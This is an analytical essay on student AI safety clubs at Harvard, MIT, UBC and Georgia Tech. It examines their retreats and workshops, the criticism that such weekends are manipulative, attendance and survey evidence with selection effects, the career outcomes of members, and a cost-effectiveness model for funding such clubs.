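HAIST opened an office in autumn 2022 and held nearly all its meetings there. The organisers thought this made the club look more professional and gave newcomers many more chances to talk to members. MAIA had to use classrooms all over campus until it could open its own office. HAIST also held weekly socials in its office, where people new to alignment could meet more experienced people. One organiser thought socials mattered little compared with research, technical training or reading groups, but the organisers at the 2024 workshop all agreed that clubs should hold socials every week or two.

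The organisers paid special attention to students who were technically skilled and very interested in the ideas, and introduced them to professionals in the field. Newer students often said these conversations had been important in getting them more involved. The clubs also paired 20 students with mentors for research projects. An organiser guessed that almost none of the students had done research before, and thought most projects were more useful as training than for their results.

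Both clubs now offer members regular discussions with outside researchers. AISST lists several professors from outside the field's usual organisations among its past guests, including the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

### The retreats

The Harvard and MIT clubs held two retreats in autumn 2022, and 85 people attended at least one. Attendees included many of the most engaged fellows, as well as facilitators, research mentors and guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. Students could therefore spend a weekend with possible future employers and with staff of Open Philanthropy, which later became the clubs' main funder.

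The organisers believed that these retreats were "unusually impactful", even compared with other retreats, because several participants at each one said they were now much more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. Many also followed up about staying involved, and some went on to help run the clubs. But the organisers had invited students who were already enthusiastic, and people often feel most committed just after an exciting weekend. Data on what the same students were doing a year later would be much stronger evidence.

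One reader, who hoped to copy the clubs' success at Stanford, thought the retreats sounded more like small conferences and asked whether smaller, more selective events would have let participants get to know each other better.

Trevor Levin, who organised the retreats with Jeyapragasan, had explained in April 2022 why he thought such weekends worked. He argued that students treat ideas in a classroom as something to discuss, and rarely as a reason to change their lives. He said a weekend away gives them time to reflect, talk one to one and imagine themselves in a different career. He recommended staying at least one night and keeping newcomers to fewer than half the participants. He guessed that 5 to 10% of participants at EA retreats made major changes to their priorities, though he wasn't confident about the figure.

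The former Columbia president thought the same conditions made retreats manipulative. Participants are in an unfamiliar place, feel uncomfortable disagreeing, and hear confident claims from impressive people with no time to check them. The former president came home from an EA retreat convinced that AI safety should come first, and began to doubt this only after several months. These criticisms were of EA retreats, but the Harvard and MIT events also took students away for a weekend with people who were already convinced.

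In August 2023 Levin withdrew his earlier recommendation, partly because he saw some merit in this criticism. He also thought that retreats cost more than he had realised, and that organisers should design them for people with a particular interest and background. The clubs had already run an event of that kind in February 2023. *Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)* invited people considering careers in AI policy to spend three days in Washington meeting professionals from research, technology policy and national security. The clubs provided travel and accommodation.

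The weekend retreats continued, usually called workshops. CAIAC, a student group, attended one in Essex, Massachusetts, in April 2025 and listed six speakers. Two were professors, and the others worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. The Anthropic speaker, Sam Marks, had organised the introductory fellowship at Harvard and MIT in 2022.

By spring 2026, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) was holding five of these workshops in Essex each academic year, each with about 40 participants and ten guests. Another job advertisement, CBAI's *Workshops and Events Lead*, was for someone to work with the two clubs and increase the number to eight. At the same size, eight workshops would provide about 320 places a year, up from 200. Each workshop is at least as large as the retreats that the Stanford reader had thought too big.

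### One participant's account

In the blog post *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8 (2026), a Carnegie Mellon student, described the workshop, which he attended in late March 2026. On the flight there, he wrote down his views so he could see how they changed. He was suspicious of AI companies, wanted to become an academic and didn't expect the world to end within five years. He noted that such trips are usually fully paid for.

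On the first day, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under various conditions, such as different kinds of regulation. The second day included several talks, small discussions and one-to-one conversations. The student spent almost every minute from 10 am to 5 am thinking and talking to people, and later suspected this had made him ill.

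Many speakers thought AI might automate their research within two or three years, which cast doubt on his academic plans. Other participants asked how much difference he could make from a university in so little time, and he argued with some of them on the bus back to Boston. He had never expected "much pushback" for wanting an academic career, but thought the criticism was fair. The advice he took most seriously came from David Bau, a Northeastern University professor and the only academic to speak that day, who told him to start a PhD only when he had something he needed to teach others.

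After the bus dropped him at MIT, he sat and thought for a long time. For the next couple of days he had an "alone" feeling, which he described as reflective and "not just depressing". He learned that others who went to these workshops had felt it too. He had also begun to question his own doubts. When he said that AI could not replace true knowledge, another participant remarked on his wording, and he later wondered whether he was just "coping".

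This is close to what the former Columbia president had warned about, since a participant with little sleep and no time to read was reconsidering his career among people who mostly disagreed with him. The student came to think that AI might soon automate research and that working at a company such as OpenAI could be reasonable, but he still wanted strict regulation and thought the field paid too little attention to dangers other than superintelligence. On the flight home he still planned to go to graduate school, though he now wanted to do much more outside research. He was glad he had gone, because the workshop had made him examine beliefs he might otherwise have left alone. This is one student's account, and he was unusual in having written down his disagreements beforehand.

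## How the groups measured success and what they said went wrong

### What the groups counted

In his plan for SAIA, Mukobi's main measure of success was the number of students who went into useful alignment work and would not have done so without the club. He thought maximising this number alone would probably be a bad strategy, so he also planned to judge how skilled and effective those students were after graduating, how strong a community the club had built and what the rest of the university thought of the club.

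Nobody can observe what a student would have done without the club, and a student who started university in 2022 would not normally graduate until 2026. Clubs that wanted to report results after a term or two had to count something other than their effect on what students did after graduating.

HAIST's first result, according to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, was that nearly all of its active members were seriously considering careers in AI safety after three months. But considering such a career was also a rough requirement for joining. The figure therefore shows that the club kept its members interested, which is useful, but not that it recruited anyone to the field. Nyandoro reported that by March 2023 the club had grown to 35 Harvard and MIT students, with roughly 50 others in its fellowship.

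For autumn 2022, HAIST and MAIA mainly reported attendance. Roughly 130 students enrolled in the introductory fellowship, and about 60 (46%) were still attending near the end of the course, when the organisers wrote *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. The two governance groups kept 14 of their 15 participants (93%). A reader from Stanford suspected that most of those 15 had already been interested in AI governance, and that a larger programme would lose more people.

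The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* later reported a similar gap with larger numbers. In 2025–26, the policy groups ended at about 85% of their starting size and the technical groups at about 50%. The policy course had been harder to get into that autumn, so its students may have been keener from the start.

The Stanford reader also wondered whether groups of ten had been too large and had caused some of the drop-out at Harvard and MIT. Georgia Tech's organisers, however, suggested starting technical groups with 10 to 12 students and policy groups with six to eight, because they found that discussion worked best with five or six people and that groups often became too small. Starting with more students keeps the discussions going, but it means planning for about half the technical students to leave.

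Attendance is useful for planning rooms and dinners, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of recruitment because, as Mukobi had expected, some students leave after learning enough to decide that the work isn't for them.

### The Harvard survey

When the Harvard organisers published their version of the course, they reported that participants had rated the programme 8.6 out of 10. They also asked students to what extent they were considering a career in AI safety, and the average answer rose from 4.7 before the programme to 7.4 after it. About 45% of students answered the first survey and about 65% the second, and about 40% dropped out in between. The organisers noted that part of the rise was probably due to selection effects, meaning changes in an average caused by who remains in the group rather than by anyone changing their mind.

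An example shows how large this effect could be, though its numbers are assumptions, not the organisers' data. Suppose that 100 students enrolled and answered the first survey, and that 40 then left. An average of 4.7 means that the 100 scores added up to 470. If the 40 who left had averaged 2, they accounted for 80 of those points, which leaves 390 for the 60 who stayed, an average of 6.5. If all 60 answered the second survey, their average rose from 6.5 to 7.4, a gain of 0.9 points rather than 2.7.

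| Average at the start, students who left | Average at the start, students who stayed | Rise among students who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.65 | 7.4 | 0 |

Attrition could explain the whole rise only if the students who left had averaged about 0.65 when they enrolled. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that people who had just applied for a course on AI safety had almost no interest in a career in it. If everyone had answered both surveys, we could be fairly confident that the students who stayed had become more interested.

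The missing answers make this much less certain. If the 65% refers to students who were still attending, then only 39 of the 60 in the example answered the second survey, and students who liked the course were probably more willing to answer. If the other 21 had averaged 5, the true average at the end was about 6.6, and students who had started at 6.5 had hardly changed. But more than half the students skipped the first survey, and if they were the less interested ones, the true starting average was below 4.7 and the rise may have been larger than it looks.

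The organisers could have removed much of this doubt by matching each student's two answers and reporting the change only for people who answered twice. That still wouldn't show what caused the change. ChatGPT came out near the end of that term, and many students who had never been to a reading group must have started thinking harder about AI. A comparison group would help to separate the fellowship's effect from ChatGPT's. The organisers could have sent the same question in December to the about 100 people who had applied to the fellowship and not enrolled. The best comparison would be between applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed, because the strongest and weakest applicants probably had different plans anyway.

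Few organisations in the field seem to do this, even those with far more staff than a student club. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation expert new to AI safety checked 17 training and talent programmes, including Pathfinder, which supports the organisers of university groups. None had published results for a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected.

The staff who ran the 2022 online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals came closer to Mukobi's measure without using a comparison group. They asked applicants about their career plans and checked two years later what the participants were doing. Of the 342 people offered a place, 18 were working on AI safety at the start and 123 were by 2024. But 85 of the additional 105 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The staff believed that most of the other 20 would not have entered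 it without the course, and that the course had helped the 85 get there faster or do better work. A student club with an application form could make the same check, and would probably also find that it had recruited far fewer people than had gone on to work in the field.

### What the Harvard and MIT organisers said went wrong

The Harvard and MIT organisers published a list of mistakes along with their results. The most serious was that MIT's programmes lost many more students than Harvard's. They gave no separate figures, but Harvard's attrition was reported as 40%. If the two clubs enrolled equal numbers, MIT would have had to lose about two-thirds of its students to produce the combined attrition of 54%.

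The organisers were still working out why, and suggested four possible causes: MIT's programmes had started later in the term, MAIA had no office, fewer groups of friends had joined together, and MIT students might dislike reading groups. All four applied to the same students in the same term, so the organisers could not tell which mattered most. In their summary they called the late start the most likely cause, but the practical remedy they put first was an office, which Open Philanthropy later helped pay for.

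The University of British Columbia's experience suggests that a club can keep students without a regular meeting room. The club's founders struggled all year to find rooms, yet thought their attendance held up well compared with other groups. They weren't sure why, but suggested that free dinners may have helped, since these were unusual for a club there. Harvard and MIT provided food too, so dinner alone can't explain the difference. The club also ran groups of six to eight, smaller than those at Harvard and MIT.

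The organisers also thought they had spent too much effort on newcomers and too little on existing members. MAIA ran no advanced meetings for its committed members until late in the term, and the organisers believed this had kept it from forming a community like Harvard's. One of them later said that most full members were too busy for the research programme and had no introductory groups to lead, which left them only a weekly reading meeting and the end-of-term retreats.

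The research programme started only in late October because the organisers had not planned on running one until then. Most of its students did little research that term. Poor task management made this harder, since organisers sometimes didn't know who was responsible for what and did the same work twice.

Finally, the organisers regretted leaving the popular material on interpretability until the seventh and eighth weeks. But only students who had stayed that long could name it as their favourite, so its popularity doesn't show that the others would have stayed for it. Georgia Tech's organisers, by contrast, plan to spend more time on strategy and the reasons for working on AI safety, and less on technical papers, after a year in which many fellows stopped attending or stopped doing the reading. They are also considering moving the reading back into the meetings, as Harvard and MIT had done.

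Nearly everything on the Harvard and MIT list is about how well the clubs attracted, kept and used people. The organisers did not discuss whether students had felt pressured to change their plans, or whether the clubs had been open enough about their motives and funding. HAIST's first announcement had considered the risk that a member might go on to build dangerous AI, but not harm to the members themselves.

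*Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, by a former organiser at Oxford, has a similar emphasis. The organiser regretted trying to serve philosophers, economists and engineers at once, copying the previous year's plan without much thought, and looking too late for a successor. The group had recruited students who liked research, and few of them wanted to run a club. The organiser also writes frankly about stress and guilt, but only about their own.

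If students were pressured, the published figures would be unlikely to show it, though none of this is evidence that they were. A student who felt pushed and stopped coming in the third week probably never filled in the final survey, so the rating of 8.6 would not include that student's opinion. A short message asking everyone who left why they did so would also have tested the explanations for MIT's losses.

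By 2025 at least one guide for organisers, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, focused more on how members felt. It warned that students could become distressed as they came to expect a catastrophe soon, and suggested that emotional support might become a group's most important function.

### Did students change careers?

The UBC founders published the clearest evidence that a successful reading group may do little to change careers. They had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety in 2024–25, the club's first year. About 50 people took part in its programmes, and its social events drew 30 to 50 or more.

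Josh expected this interest to lead to career changes. He believed that AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, and that most students choose careers with so little thought that a strong argument might redirect many of them. To test this, the founders asked participants in the first and last sessions of the technical course whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 3.41 among 22 people in the first session to 3.69 among 16 in the last. The median was 3.5 both times.

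A rise this small could easily come from differences in who answered each survey. Suppose the 16 people who answered at the end were among the original 22. If the other six averaged about 2.7 at the start, the group's average would have risen this much without anyone changing their answer. That is just below the middle of the scale, whereas at Harvard the people who didn't answer again would have had to average close to zero. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, though, because it is easier to say that you are considering a career than that you intend to pursue one.

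Lucy and Josh offered several explanations. Paid jobs in AI safety are scarce and competitive, Vancouver has no major organisation in the field, and the club had no famous alumni to show that such a career was possible. Some students also had to think about money or their families' expectations. Others may not have believed strongly enough in the danger, or may have needed months or years to take it in. Most of the club's members cared mainly about present-day harms from AI, while the survey question was about catastrophes, which may be a simpler explanation.

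The founders knew of about seven former participants now working in AI safety, and guessed that the club had helped cause at least some of those decisions. Such counts need care, because a club can also attract people who already know the field. Lucy, for example, happened to mention AI timelines at a dance class to someone who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the club's events and later won places on two competitive research fellowships, but it would be wrong to count him as someone the club had introduced to the field. Lucy and Josh concluded that organising a group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans".

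A club may keep few participants even when its course is popular. In their report on Georgia Tech's group in 2024–25, Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20% of fellows (the people who took the course) became engaged members. They also estimated that more than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had been fellows, so the course was still a good way to find future members.

A year later, the group reported that more than 15 members had won paid fellowships or full-time jobs since its previous report, at places including Anthropic, METR and the Georgia House of Representatives. The organisers called it "an outlier year", so the figure is a poor guide to what other clubs can expect, and a fellowship of a few months may not lead to a career. The group had accepted about 170 people into its courses during the year, but some of the successful members had joined earlier, so dividing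 15 by 170 would not give a success rate.

The organisers also observed that almost everyone in the group who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an early interest in AI safety. They took this as a reason to spend more time on a few promising people, especially in one-to-one conversations. This pattern also makes the group's contribution harder to judge, because students with an early interest are the most likely to have found the field by themselves. One former member, though, said the group had played "a substantial role" in introducing them to the subject, which they now work on full time.

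In some of Georgia Tech's other programmes, early enthusiasm was a poor predictor of results. In spring 2025, its new groups for learning technical skills had eight members, most of whom planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. By 2026 about 40 people had taken part, but only two still worked with the club, and the organisers closed the programme. Some of the others may be working on AI safety elsewhere, but the organisers had clearly hoped to keep more of them.

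### Research papers and the organisers' own careers

Harvard's club has also pointed to its members' research, counting over 24 technical papers and governance works released since 1 June 2024 (AISST, 2024). Undergraduates led or contributed substantially to many of them. One undergraduate was the sole author of a report on how a government regulator might license large AI projects, and another helped develop a method for interrupting a language model when it begins to produce harmful text.

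The list is good evidence that the club had capable researchers, but the authors also included doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and Sam Marks, who was by then at Anthropic. Three of the papers were about medical scanning. AISST wrote that many members "come to AISST equipped to contribute", while others learned through its courses and meetings. It did not say how many belonged to each group, so readers can't tell from the total how much of the research came from people the club had recruited or trained.

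Several authors had also helped run the club. Marks organised the introductory fellowship in 2022, Oam Patel organised that year's research programme, and Gabe Wu and Nikola Jurković were the club's director and deputy director in 2024. According to *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, the most impactful careers to come out of university groups have often been the organisers' own. Parv, one of Georgia Tech's main success stories, co-wrote both of its reports. He became an organiser within about a week of having dinner with Yixiong and is now chief of staff at METR. Lucy and Josh said that running the UBC club had connected them to the field.

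Running a club may improve students' career prospects by giving them practice in management and a reason to contact professionals. But many organisers were committed to AI safety before they started. Davies, for example, founded HAIST because he was already worried about AI. Running a club can also slow a career down. One former founder regretted much of the time they spent on it, believing they would have done more good by learning to do the research themselves.

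### Estimating value for money

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a model to help funders decide whether a club is worth its cost even when nobody has measured its effect. It covers an imaginary club that resembles HAIST, MAIA or SAIA and has a budget of $350,000.

The modellers measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a full year's work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist is at peak productivity and works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hold up against attempts to fool them). The modellers gave more weight to more relevant work and less to work done later. The club's benefit is the amount of research its students would do over their careers with the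 club, minus the amount they would do without it.

The modellers built up the estimate in stages. Based only on the club's costs and number of students, it was 180 research years. It fell to 170 when they allowed for the chance that students become researchers and the kinds of jobs they get, then rose to 980 when they included differences in ability and research topic. Finally, they allowed for researchers who are less productive early on or leave the field, and treated research as worth 20% less for each year of delay. That reduced the total to 50 research years, or about 140 per million dollars.

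On this estimate, funding a club is more cost-effective than paying a talented PhD student directly (35 per million dollars) and nearly as cost-effective as paying a talented research scientist (170). Small research stipends for undergraduates rank highest, at 340. The model covers only technical research, so it leaves out the value of students who go into policy.

These results depend heavily on judgement. The modellers called their inputs "first-pass guesses" and said that most had come second-hand after a moment's thought. Two reasonable views about which research topics matter could produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand. The club ranks first among the student programmes if research done soon is worth far more than research done later, because its members include PhD students who will start work early. It ranks joint last if delay matters very little.

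One reader asked which inputs came from evidence such as participant surveys and which from the Center's own opinions. For a student club, the most important input is how many members would have gone into safety research anyway. The attendance counts and before-and-after averages from the autumn 2022 programmes at Harvard and MIT don't measure this.
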